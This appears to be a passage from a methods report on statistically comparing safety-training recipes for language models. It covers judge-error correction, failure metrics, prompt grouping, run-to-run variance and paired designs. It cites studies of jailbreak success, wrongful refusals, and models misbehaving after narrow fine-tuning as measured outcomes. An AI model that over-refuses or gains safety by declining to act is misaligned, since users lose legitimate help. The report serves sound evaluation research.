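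An error that large need not affect the ranking of models if it is the same for every model. The researchers labelled about 290 responses from each of four models. The judge gave two of these models the same non-refusal rate, 49.3%, while the human labels gave 26.7% and 33.9%. The 7-point gap between the human rates has a standard error of roughly 4 points, so it could be partly chance. A test across the 25 data mixes found no sign that the judge's reliability depended on the mix, but with about 16 labelled responses per mix, it had little chance of detecting a difference.

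The human labels were also an imperfect standard. The two labellers disagreed 152 times over whether a response was a refusal or harmless compliance, and in 145 of those cases the same labeller chose "refusal".

### Correcting the judge with human labels

If the developer knows the judge's error rates for an arm, rearranging the formula gives the true failure rate:

p = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

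For recipe A this is (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85, and for recipe B it is (0.30 − 0.15) / 0.75. Both equal 20%, so the false gap disappears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes this correction together with a confidence interval. People label a subsample of responses to estimate the error rates.

The subsample has to cover every arm. If the developer pooled the labels and used the average false-alarm rate of 10% for both recipes, the formula would give 15% for A and 25% for B, and the false gap would grow from 8 points to 10. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind.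 Using separate error rates for each model moved the estimate close to zero, but the interval was more than 100 points wide because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

*Prediction-powered inference* works better with a poor judge. It starts with the judge's failure rate on all the responses, then adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's in the subsample. Suppose the judge flags 30% of recipe B's 400 role-play responses. In a random 100 of them, it flags 32 while people find 21 failures. The corrected rate is 30 − 11 = 19%. A refined version gives the judge's labels less weight the worse they track the human labels, so with a useless judge the estimate uses only the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, this version picked the right model but estimated its lead at about 15 points.

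The correction needs many human labels. With 100 labels per arm and the error rates of recipes A and B, the corrected difference in the role-play group would have a standard error of about 4.7 points, compared with 5.7 from the human labels alone. Collecting 100 labels per arm in each of five groups would take 5,000 labels for ten arms. A developer who can't collect that many could label only the baseline and the leading recipes, in the groups that will decide which recipe to use. Crayton tried the correction with 48 labels per arm, and one corrected gap of 3.2 points had an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

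*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) offers software that reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when the squared correlation between its scores and the human labels is at least 0.4. The judge in the invented example reaches about 0.67 on recipe A and only 0.43 on recipe B. Arawjo also warns that high agreement between a judge and human raters does not prevent false findings, although researchers often cite such agreement to justify using raw judge scores.

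Judge error can also vary between prompt groups, so each group needs its own labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a version of the correction in which the judge's reliability can differ between kinds of output. Within each arm and group, the developer should randomly choose which responses to label, or record each response's chance of selection and reweight. In another audit by Chang and colleagues, two judges disagreed on 40% of the labelled responses. The main judge was right on 75.8% of them, but on 88.0% after reweighting to match the full set.

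Labelling only the responses that the judge flagged takes less work, but it can't reveal failures the judge missed. It measures the judge's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, and precision depends on the failure rate. With recipe B's error rates, precision is 60% when 20% of responses are failures and 40% when 10% are. A developer who measured precision on the baseline and applied it to a safer model would therefore overstate the safer model's failure rate.

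### Points or ratios

Even with perfect labels, a recipe can help one group of prompts more than another on one scale but not on a different scale. The *odds* of failure are the number of failures for each non-failure, so a 40% failure rate means odds of 40 to 60. If a recipe halves the odds in every group, a group that starts at 40% ends up at 20 to 60, or 25%. A group that starts at 4%, or 4 to 96, ends up at 2 to 96, or about 2%. The recipe helps both groups equally when measured by odds, but the failure rate falls by 15 percentage points in the first group and only about 2 in the second.

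| Measure | Group at 40% | Group at 4% | Where the recipe helps more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in failure rates | −15 points | −2 points | Group at 40% |
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.63 | 0.51 | Group at 4% |
| Odds ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 | Same in both |

Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) give a medical example in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*. A treatment for high blood pressure multiplied the five-year risk of stroke by 0.6 in both moderate-risk and mild-risk patients. The risk fell by 8 percentage points in the moderate-risk group and by 0.6 percentage points in the mild-risk group, so doctors would have to treat 13 moderate-risk patients or 167 mild-risk patients to prevent one stroke.

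Percentage points are a good measure for choosing which recipe to release, because they convert directly into numbers of failures. Over a million prompts in each group, the recipe above would prevent 150,000 failures in the group with a 40% failure rate and about 20,000 in the group with a 4% rate. The overall effect in points is also the average of the group effects, weighted by each group's share of traffic, which isn't true of odds ratios. If the two groups are equally common, the overall failure rate falls from 22% to 13.5%, an odds ratio of 0.55, even though the ratio is 0.50 in each group.

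Ratios suit decisions about attackers who can try again. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs an average of 25 attempts to succeed when the failure rate is 4%, and 50 when it is 2%. Lowering the rate from 40% to 25% only raises the average from 2.5 attempts to 4. A ratio can also better predict how a recipe will do on a new starting model. A model that fails 5% of the time can't improve by 10 points, but its failure rate could halve, though the developer would still have to test this. For similar reasons, outcome models often use odds, which keep predicted rates between 0 and 1. The developer can then convert the results to points for the final decision.

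A ratio of rates also depends on whether the developer counts failures or safe answers. Cutting the failure rate from 4% to 2% halves the failures but raises the number of safe answers by only 2%. An odds ratio just becomes its reciprocal when the developer counts safe answers instead.

Very low failure rates can make both the difference and the ratio misleading. Suppose the baseline fails on 4 of 400 prompts and a recipe fails on 2. The difference of half a percentage point looks negligible, even if each failure would be a disaster. The ratio of 0.5 looks impressive, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.7. If the baseline never fails, the ratio is undefined. With rates this low, the developer should report the counts and test more prompts before claiming an improvement.

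The decision at hand is a better guide to choosing a failure measure than how uniform the effect looks across groups. *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (2022) argues against choosing a measure for its statistical properties.

### Forming the groups

Prompt groups are defined by features known before any model answers, and each added feature leaves fewer prompts in each group. Ten topics, eight languages and five types of attack make 400 combinations, so a test of 2,000 prompts would have an average of five per combination. For failure rates of 20% and 10%, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points with 400 prompts per arm, 5 points with 100 and 11 points with 20, if the two arms' results are independent. A group of 20 prompts is therefore nearly useless for detecting a 10-point effect. A feature is worth using if the developer would act on a difference between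 the groups it defines, for instance because the safety policy treats them differently or because their shares of traffic are likely to change.

At least one group should consist of harmless prompts, with wrongful refusal as the failure. In all five groups of the invented example, the failure is an unsafe answer, so a recipe that taught a model to refuse everything would have a failure rate of 0%. Adding a group of 400 harmless prompts would reveal the wrongful refusals. The developer should report these separately, because adding them to unsafe answers would treat the two as equally harmful.

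The harmless prompts must be difficult enough to provoke some refusals. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, included harmless control prompts in a test of 25 models and recorded one wrongful refusal in 2,000 responses. Prompts that easy can't be used to tell a cautious recipe from an overcautious one, so harmless questions that sound dangerous are more informative.

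Harmless prompts can also expose errors in the scoring. When Cartagena and Teixeira gave their models permitted tasks, the rules for forbidden tool calls flagged 14.2% of DeepSeek V3.2's runs and none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Fixed rules can therefore have different false-alarm rates for different models, as a judge can. Part of the difference came from real behaviour, since DeepSeek tended to request more data than the task needed.

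### Groups named in advance and groups found in the data

A developer who names the groups before the test knows the purpose of each one and can plan its sample size, but may miss the division that matters. For example, the developer might group prompts only by topic when a recipe fails mainly on long prompts. An algorithm such as a decision tree can search many features for the groups where two arms differ most.

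The search also finds differences that are due to chance. Suppose an algorithm divides the 2,000 prompts into 50 groups of 40 and compares the baseline with a recipe that has no effect, so that both fail 20% of the time in every group. The difference within each group has a standard error of about 9 points. In the group where the recipe looks best, it will typically appear to lower the failure rate by about 20 points. Naming groups in advance limits how many the developer looks at, though chance findings are still possible.

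A group found by search therefore needs a test on new prompts. The developer writes down the rule that defines the group, collects new prompts that satisfy it and estimates the effect from those alone. Chang and colleagues used a related safeguard when they selected the tenth of prompts that each model failed on most often. They selected the prompts using half of the model's responses and measured the failure rate on the other half, so that chance failures in the first half could not inflate the result. New responses to the same prompts are enough for a claim about those prompts, but a claim about a *kind* of prompt needs new prompts, because the original ones may be unusual examples of their kind.

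### Why a model's own response should not define a group

Leaving refused prompts out of the failure rates would measure each arm on a different set of prompts, because a recipe changes which prompts the model refuses.

In the role-play group, the baseline model fails on 80 of 400 prompts, and a model trained with a good recipe fails on 40. Suppose the baseline refuses 200 of the prompts and the recipe's model refuses 320. If we count only the prompts each model answered, the failure rate is 40% (80 of 200) for the baseline and 50% (40 of 80) for the recipe's model. The recipe looks worse on this measure even though it halved the number of failures.

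Cartagena and Teixeira's results show how much it can matter to count only runs with at least one tool call. Under a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of all runs, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Among runs with at least one tool call, the rates for all six models fell between 11% and 24%. The researchers conclude that Claude's lead came mostly from avoiding tools, not from better judgement about which calls to make. This helps explain how the models differ, but it doesn't show that they are equally safe. Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs, and if a model stays safe by declining to act, leaving out those runs removes the effect the developer wants to measure.

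The same concern applies to filters based on whether a model understood the prompt. Wang and colleagues compared vague and more specific wordings of the same risky request. Their main analysis included only pairs where the model had correctly restated the intent of both wordings. More specific wording lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 points in these pairs and by 16.4 points in all pairs. This filter made little difference, but with a stricter one that kept about a quarter of the pairs, the drop was 6.4 points. Reporting the unfiltered result alongside the filtered ones, as Wang and colleagues do, lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on the filter.

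A developer can group prompts by difficulty using the answers of a model that is not one of the arms. An older model's refusals, recorded before the test, are fixed for each prompt, so every arm is tested on the same prompts in each group.

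## Separating a recipe's effect from variation between training runs

With enough prompts, a developer can tell which of two models fails less. But the recipe that produced that model might not do better if the developer ran both recipes again.

Suppose a model trained with the recipe fails on 10% of role-play prompts and the baseline fails on 20%, but further runs of the recipe would give failure rates anywhere between 8% and 20%. The developer then has an unusually good model from a mediocre recipe. Releasing that model makes sense, but using the recipe again next year may produce a model that fails more often.

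### Three sources of error

Suppose each arm has R training runs, and every resulting model answers the same n prompts from one group, m times each. The variance of the estimated group effect is then roughly

Var(effect) = 2σ²_run / R + σ²_prompt / n + 2σ²_response / (R × n × m)

Here σ_run is the standard deviation of the failure rate between runs of one arm, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation of the effect from prompt to prompt. σ²_response is the variance from randomness in the answers, calculated as the average of p(1 − p), where p is a model's chance of failing on a given prompt. For simplicity, the formula uses one run variance and one response variance for both arms. It also omits a term for prompts on which runs of one recipe happen to disagree. That term shrinks as either R or n grows.

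The number of prompts, n, appears only in the second and third terms, so adding prompts does not change the first. The table shows this for the role-play group, using an invented σ_run of 3 percentage points and one response per prompt.

| Runs per arm | Prompts | Error from runs | Error from prompts and responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
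| 3 | 400 | 2.4 | at most 2.5 | at most 3.5 |

Tripling the number of training runs helps more than using ten times as many prompts, and needs fewer responses. But more runs can't replace prompts entirely. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that researchers who vary the training seed but keep the same questions miss the error from the choice of questions.

A developer can't estimate the first term with only one run per recipe. A model's failure rate is its recipe's average plus that run's deviation from the average, and the data contain only the sum. A measured effect of −10 points could mean a true effect of −10 and two typical runs, or a true effect of −4, a lucky run of the recipe and an unlucky run of the baseline. A significance test based on 400 prompts can't distinguish these cases, because it compares only the two models. To estimate σ_run, the developer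 has to train with at least one recipe twice.

### An experiment with 150 models

Chang and colleagues built the 150 models used in their judge audit to measure how much a seed alone changes the results. For each of 25 mixes of pretraining data, they took three 1-billion-parameter base models that differed only in pretraining seed. They gave two copies of each of these 75 models the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. Every resulting model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Chang and colleagues call the 25 data mixes "recipes", but this report uses that word only for safety training.

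For each pair of models, they correlated the failure rates prompt by prompt and corrected the result for sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data mix, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two models built on the same pretraining run fail on nearly the same prompts. The correlation between two models' failures drops when their pretraining runs differ, and drops only a little further when the data differ too. The correlations followed this order in all 25 data mixes. Reusing the seed doesn't prevent the drop. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, and models built on the three runs had an average correlation of only 0.844, because small numerical differences between otherwise identical computations had made the runs diverge.

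The data mix affects the average failure rate more than it affects the pattern of failures. After a correction for judge errors, the data mix accounted for 49% of the variance in models' average failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain. The interval for the data mix is 12% to 70%, and a second judge's uncorrected labels gave 23% for the data mix, 49% for the pretraining run and 28% for the seed.

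On the main judge's scale, the standard deviations were 3.5 points between data mixes, 2.7 between pretraining runs and 2.1 between safety-training seeds. Sampling noise was only 0.15 points because each model gave more than 64,000 responses, but collecting more responses per model does not reduce the variation between runs.

A single model's failure rate was an estimate of its data mix's average with a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the typical difference between mixes. When Chang and colleagues compared two mixes using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases. The order was reversed in 14.8% of cases when the mixes' averages were at least 2 points apart, and in 0.6% when they were at least 8 points apart.

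With three base models and one safety-training run on each, the standard error fell to 1.99 points. With four safety-training runs on a single base model, it was higher, at 2.93 points, because repeating the safety training can't average out random variation between pretraining runs. By the researchers' formula, reaching a standard error of 1 point would take 12 base models.

### What this means for comparing safety recipes

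The 25 alternatives in this experiment were mixes of pretraining data. The safety training stayed the same apart from the order of its examples, so the 49% doesn't measure how much of the variance a choice among safety recipes would explain. The seed results also may not transfer to every recipe. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model trains on its own responses, so a chance difference early in training could affect the rest of the run. All the models were small and came from one family.

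If the figures do carry over, a developer who trains every recipe from one base model, and plans to keep using that model, faces mainly the 2.1 points of variation from safety training. With one run per recipe, this variation would give the difference between two recipes a standard error of 3.0 points. If each recipe started from its own base model, pretraining variation would raise the standard error to 4.8 points.

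Variation between runs can be larger within a prompt group than these averages suggest. In a check on another 1B model, Chang and colleagues repeated only the last stage of safety training with three seeds. Refusal rates differed by up to 2.8 points on one set of harmful requests, 6.3 points on a set of jailbreaks and harmless prompts that resemble them, and 7.6 points on harmless prompts that models often refuse. A developer who wants to estimate a recipe's effect on each group therefore needs σ_run for each group as well as for the overall average.

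Rankings of attacks were even less stable. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates against a model remained the most effective in 67% of cases after a new safety-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, which explains some of the changes. Even so, a finding that a model is weakest against role-play may not hold for the next base model.

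In a smaller experiment that does compare two safety recipes, Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples in the first stage of training with the same number from other public collections. They had expected more failures, but the judged failure rate fell from 49% to 25% on the main data mix, and from 52% to 36% and 52% to 38% on two other mixes. Differences in random seed alone are very unlikely to produce effects that large.

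The new safety data also changed which prompts failed. Models built on the same pretraining run but with different safety data had a correlation of 0.558, well below the 0.811 for models with different pretraining runs but the same safety training. The pretraining run is therefore not always the main influence on which jailbreaks succeed. Most of the drop came from prompts in the WildJailbreak test set, probably because the original safety data had included examples from WildJailbreak's training set.

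### Starting every recipe from the same base models

A developer can remove much of the pretraining variation without training any extra models, by starting every recipe from the same base models. The failure rate of recipe k on base model b can be written as

rate(k, b) = base(b) + recipe(k) + interaction(k, b) + run

The term base(b) covers whatever makes a base model more or less prone to failure under every recipe. It cancels when the developer subtracts the failure rate of a baseline trained from the same base model. With the standard deviations above and no interaction, the standard error of the difference falls from 4.8 to 3.0 points.

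This matters especially for wrongful refusals. In one set of models from Chang and colleagues, all 12 had the same pretraining data and safety training. The four built on one base model answered an average of 60% of harmless prompts, while the four built on another answered 72%. If a developer had used a different recipe on each base model, the recipes would have seemed to differ by about 11 points solely because of the base model.

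The interaction term doesn't cancel, and it is large if a recipe helps some base models much more than others. The new safety data, for example, had effects of −24, −16 and −14 points on the three data mixes. *Similar Models Learn Differently* shows that testing the base models beforehand may not reveal such an interaction. After the first stage of instruction training, its web-text and safety-corpus models behaved almost identically, with refusal rates about a point apart. The same preference training then cut refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web-text model and 24.0 points in the safety-corpus model, averaged over three seeds. The gap nearly disappeared when the text that differed between the two models made up a much smaller share of pretraining.

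To claim that a recipe works on new base models, the developer needs to try it on several. With B base models and P runs of each arm on each one, the run-related variance of the average effect is

(σ²_interaction + 2σ²_run / P) / B

Suppose the true effect varies between base models with a standard deviation of 5 points, σ_run is 2.1 points and the developer has six runs per arm. Training all six from one base model gives a standard error of 5.1 points. Two runs on each of three base models give 3.1 points, and one run on each of six gives 2.4. The base models also need to resemble the ones the developer will use later, since an average over six small, old models is weak evidence about a large new one.

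Some researchers already test safety training this way. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on three base models, using the same five seeds for each method. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) trains 15 models that differ only in the seed and the file of preference data, then compares them seed by seed. Matching the seeds takes no extra compute, but it may not remove much noise. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, pretraining runs that shared only their initial weights, or only the order of their data, were no more alike than runs that shared neither.

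### How much fine-tuning seeds change the results

Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes much less compute to repeat than pretraining. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of ordinary instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and collection. They then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. In all four combinations, the models complied with substantially more of these requests after fine-tuning.

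The size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. Some of that gap is sampling noise, which could by itself produce a spread of 4 or 5 points among five identical models. A single run is enough to show that this fine-tuning weakened safety, but not to compare two fixes whose results differ by 5 points.

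Seeds can have large effects on bigger models too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used an adapter (a small set of added weights) to train a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. After several rounds of comparing training data and recipes, they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a reasoning test. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions.

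The low-scoring run did much worse on logic questions, with 35.6% accuracy compared with 56.2% and 54.0% in the other two runs. It also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3%. Other measures barely differed between runs, and all three models reasoned in Greek almost every time. An average and a standard deviation describe this pattern poorly, because it looks more like an occasional failed run than ordinary variation. Reporting every run's result would let readers see the difference.

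These scores measure accuracy, so they don't show how much safety failures would vary. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), attack success rates had standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points over three seeds. *Safety for Whom?* compares two seeds for each of three recipes. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers to harmful requests but 8.0 points for wrongful refusals on XSTest. Whether a failure appears at all can also depend on the seed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested whether training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes models misbehave in unrelated areas, and only 2 of 12 open models did so consistently across seeds.

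At the other extreme, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that scores on a mathematics test varied by 0.3 points across three training runs, about as much as when the same model was tested again. Because σ_run differs so much between studies, a developer can't safely use another study's value.

### How many runs to train

Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of runs per arm needed to detect a true difference Δ with 90% probability, at the usual 5% significance level:

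runs per arm = 2 × (3.24 × σ_run / Δ)²

They estimated that the standard deviation between training runs (σ_run) was 4.4 points. With that much variation, they would have needed about 11 runs per arm to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. The table compares the 4.4-point estimate with the 2.1 points that Chang and colleagues found for variation between safety-training seeds.

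| True difference between recipes | Runs per arm if σ_run is 2.1 points | Runs per arm if σ_run is 4.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 5 |
| 5 points | 4 | 17 |
| 3 points | 11 | 46 |

These numbers are minimums because they exclude noise from prompts and responses and are calculated as if σ_run were known. An estimate of σ_run from only a few runs is imprecise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for their estimate of 4.4. A developer with ten arms can get a more precise estimate by running each arm twice and pooling the differences within arms. The interval then extends from about 0.7 to 1.75 times the estimate, provided that run-to-run variation is similar across arms.

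Three matched pairs of training runs can be enough to detect a recipe's effect if the effect is consistent. In *DISCOVER* (2026), a method for choosing training data beat random choice in all three pairs, by an average of 3.25 points (95% interval 2.12 to 4.37). With half as much training data, the method was still about 3 points better on average, but random choice did better in the first pair.

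A developer comparing ten recipes doesn't have to repeat all of them equally. One run of each can eliminate the worst recipes. If σ_run is 2.1 points, a recipe that comes out 10 points behind the leader is very unlikely to be better than it. The developer can then rerun the recipes within about 6 points of the leader, and use only the new runs for the final comparison, since some of these recipes may have been kept because of a lucky first run.

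The baseline should get more runs than any single recipe. If its only run happens to be 4 points worse than usual, all nine recipes look 4 points better than they are. For a fixed total number of runs, the nine comparisons with the baseline are most precise when the baseline gets three (the square root of nine) times as many runs as each recipe.

Every arm should also use the same rule for turning runs into a result. Training three models and releasing the best is reasonable, but with a σ_run of 2.1 points, the best of three will on average be 1.8 points better than a single run of the same recipe. Comparing one recipe's best of three with another's only run therefore favors the first recipe even if the two are equally effective.

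Kirouane and Petrocheilos gained repetition without running the same configuration many times. Only one accuracy effect passed their check, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training and estimated across 15 separately trained arms. A developer can plan for this kind of repetition by combining components, for example by training with and without extra refusal examples under several settings. Every run then contributes to the estimate for each component. Each estimate is an average over the other settings, so it can hide that a component helps under some and harms under others.

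### Dividing the budget between runs and prompts

The best balance depends on what a training run costs compared with a graded response. If each run answers a fresh sample of prompts from one group, once each, the most efficient number of prompts per run is

n = √(cost of a run / cost of a response) × √(p(1 − p)) / σ_run

where p is the failure rate.

Chang and colleagues spent about 30 hours of GPU time on the safety training of each model, and less than 2 hours on generating and judging about 125,000 responses. With those amounts of compute, a failure rate of 20% and a σ_run of 2.1 points, the formula gives about 27,000 prompts per run. Few developers have that many distinct prompts in a group, but fewer are enough. With 400 prompts, the variance from testing is about equal to the variance between runs. With 4,000, it is less than a tenth of the variance between runs, so any further compute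 is better spent on training more models.

If people grade the responses and a training run costs as much as 1,000 graded responses, the formula gives about 600 prompts per run. When all runs share one list of prompts, adding runs does not remove some of the error from the choice of prompts, which is a reason to make the list longer.

New prompts are usually more useful than repeated answers to old ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a fixed number of model calls between new questions, new wordings and repeats on a general-knowledge test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to add questions first.

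Pretraining a new base model is the kind of repetition that takes the most compute. Chang and colleagues used about 745 hours of processor time to pretrain the 1B model once, as much as 25 rounds of safety training. Most developers will have to use base models they already own or can download. These differ in size and data as well as seed, so they test the recipe under a wider range of conditions than new seeds would.

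When even a second safety-training run is too expensive, the last few checkpoints of the first run can partly substitute for it. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating training noise from the variation between final checkpoints. The checkpoints share a base model and almost all of their training, so comparing them misses the effects of chance early in the run. Still, if a model's failure rate moves by 5 points between its last few checkpoints, a 3-point lead over a model trained with another recipe is not good evidence that its recipe is better.

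## Estimating effects when every model answers every prompt

In a full grid, estimating a recipe's effect takes little more than subtraction. For prompt i and recipe k, the developer calculates the *paired difference*

D_ik = Y_i(t_k) − Y_i(t_0)

D_ik is −1 if only the baseline failed, +1 if only the recipe's model failed, and 0 if both or neither failed. The estimated group effect is the average of D_ik over the group. The standard errors in this section leave out variation between training runs, so they apply only to the models tested, not to the recipes used to train them.

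Here is one way the two models' failures in the role-play group could overlap:

| | Recipe's model fails | Recipe's model is safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline fails | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Baseline is safe | 8 | 312 | 320 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The recipe repaired 48 prompts and broke 8, so the average difference is (8 − 48)/400, or −10 points.

### Regressing the differences on prompt features

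The developer can regress D on the prompts' features to see how the effect varies. If the only features are indicators for the five groups, the regression gives the average of D in each group. Adding prompt length would show whether the recipe helps less on long prompts within a group.

The *T-learner* is the meta-learner that fits a separate outcome model to each arm and subtracts the baseline's prediction from the recipe's. With linear least squares on a full grid, it gives exactly the same answer as regressing D. Let X be the table of features, with one row per prompt, and let Y_k and Y_0 be the columns of outcomes. Both arms answered the same prompts, so X is the same for both, and the difference between their fitted coefficients is

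(X′X)⁻¹X′Y_k − (X′X)⁻¹X′Y_0 = (X′X)⁻¹X′D_k

The right-hand side is the regression of D on the features. A developer with a full grid and a linear model therefore gains nothing by using a T-learner.

The two methods can give different answers if some scores are missing in one arm, because X then differs between arms. They also differ for flexible methods such as random forests, which would split the prompts differently in each arm. Regressing D is then often easier, because a model's failures may depend on topic, wording and length in complicated ways even if the recipe lowers the failure rate by the same amount on every prompt. Two separate forests would each have to learn that complicated pattern, and their errors would not fully cancel.

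The number of arms doesn't appear in the formula, so for a given set of prompts, the error in one recipe's estimated effect is the same whether the grid has two arms or fifty. Adding an arm to a grid leaves the other estimates unchanged but requires 2,000 more responses, so fifty arms would need 100,000. Under sparse assignment with a fixed number of responses, each new arm takes prompts away from the others.

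### How much pairing helps

The variance of a paired difference is

Var(D) = p_k(1 − p_k) + p_0(1 − p_0) − 2r√(p_k(1 − p_k) × p_0(1 − p_0))

where r is the correlation between the two models' outcomes across prompts. In the table above r is 0.5, so the variance is 0.09 + 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.13. Without pairing it would be 0.25.

| Prompts per arm in the group | Same prompts in both arms | Standard error | 95% interval for an effect of −10 |
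|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | no | 7.9 points | −25.5 to +5.5 |
| 40 | yes | 5.7 points | −21.2 to +1.2 |
| 400 | no | 2.5 points | −14.9 to −5.1 |
| 400 | yes | 1.8 points | −13.5 to −6.5 |

Most of the full grid's advantage over the sparse design comes from having ten times as many responses. With a budget of 2,000 responses, a grid can include only 200 prompts, or 40 per group, the same number per arm as in the sparse design. Pairing alone then lowers the standard error from 7.9 to 5.7 points. Without pairing, that precision would take about 77 prompts per arm. The small grid also requires writing 1,800 fewer prompts, though its interval for this group still includes zero.

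The benefit depends on how much the failures overlap. If the recipe had repaired 40 prompts and broken none, the standard error with 400 prompts would be 1.5 points. If it had repaired all 80 and broken 40 others, the standard error would be 2.7 points, slightly worse than with separate prompts. The developer can calculate r from the grid.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for tests of ability. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on evaluations such as coding and mathematics tests. On many of these evaluations, the variance of the paired difference was close to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's outcomes. If two similar models answered separate questions, the difference would have twice that variance, so Wang's result implies a correlation of about 0.5.

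Wang divides the noise in a score into *prediction noise*, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Pairing mainly reduces data noise, because similar models tend to find the same questions hard. Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, with two models that each solve about half:

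| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| One answer each, unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Averaged answers, unpaired | 4 points | 8 points |
| One answer each, paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Averaged answers, paired | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. The imbalance was greatest when Wang compared two training runs from the same checkpoint on 500 software tasks, a case that resembles a comparison of recipes. There, data noise was about a sixth of prediction noise. With one answer per task, the better run led by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

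Lowering the temperature can reduce prediction noise without reducing total noise, so it is not a substitute for averaging. On one coding test, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, but total noise was about the same. A model that always gives the same answer to a borderline question still gets a result that depends on which borderline questions are in the test.

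All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and safety recipes may have a larger effect on which prompts fail than ordinary training has on which problems a model can solve. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.558 between underlying failure rates after changing the safety data, but single answers would correlate less. If randomness in the answers made up half of their variance, r would be about 0.28, and the standard error in the role-play group would be 2.1 points rather than 1.8.

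### Repeated answers to the same prompt

When each model answers a prompt several times, the developer averages each model's outcomes on that prompt and then subtracts one average from the other. D can then take values between −1 and 1, and every prompt still counts once.

How much this helps depends on what the developer wants to estimate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes performance on a fixed list of tasks from performance on the wider population those tasks came from. More attempts per task can make the first estimate arbitrarily precise, but part of the uncertainty in the second shrinks only with more tasks. In the role-play group, suppose that 0.05 of the variance of 0.13 comes from real differences in the effect between prompts, and 0.08 from randomness in the answers. Five answers per prompt would lower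 the standard error from 1.8 to 1.3 points, and no number of answers could lower it below 1.1. The same number of answers spread over five times as many prompts would lower it to 0.8.

Repeats are more useful when new prompts are hard to get, or when the results for some prompts are much less certain than for others. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a procedure that uses the results so far to decide which prompts to sample again. In the paper's four case studies, this procedure needed fewer samples than sampling every prompt equally often.

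Repeats are also necessary if the outcome involves repeated attempts, such as whether a model stays safe through 60 attacks. Testing this directly takes at least 60 answers per prompt. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, estimate such outcomes from fewer answers by fitting one distribution to the success probabilities of all the prompts. On mathematics and science questions, they used 10 answers per question to predict how often a model would succeed 60 times in a row. Their average error was 4.9 points, compared with 12.0 for a method that treated each question's observed success rate as exact. Direct estimates were more accurate once there were as many answers per question as attempts. For safety, "success" would mean a safe answer. The study covered only reasoning tests, and failures on harmful prompts may follow a different distribution.

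### Prompts from the same template

Shared templates matter less when comparing two models on the same prompts than when estimating a single model's failure rate, because a template that is hard for both models cancels out of the difference. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, gave four models the same 120 prompts, five times each. In most comparisons, its analysis widens the error bars to account for repeated answers to the same prompt. It does not do so when comparing models, because sharing the prompts makes those comparisons more precise.

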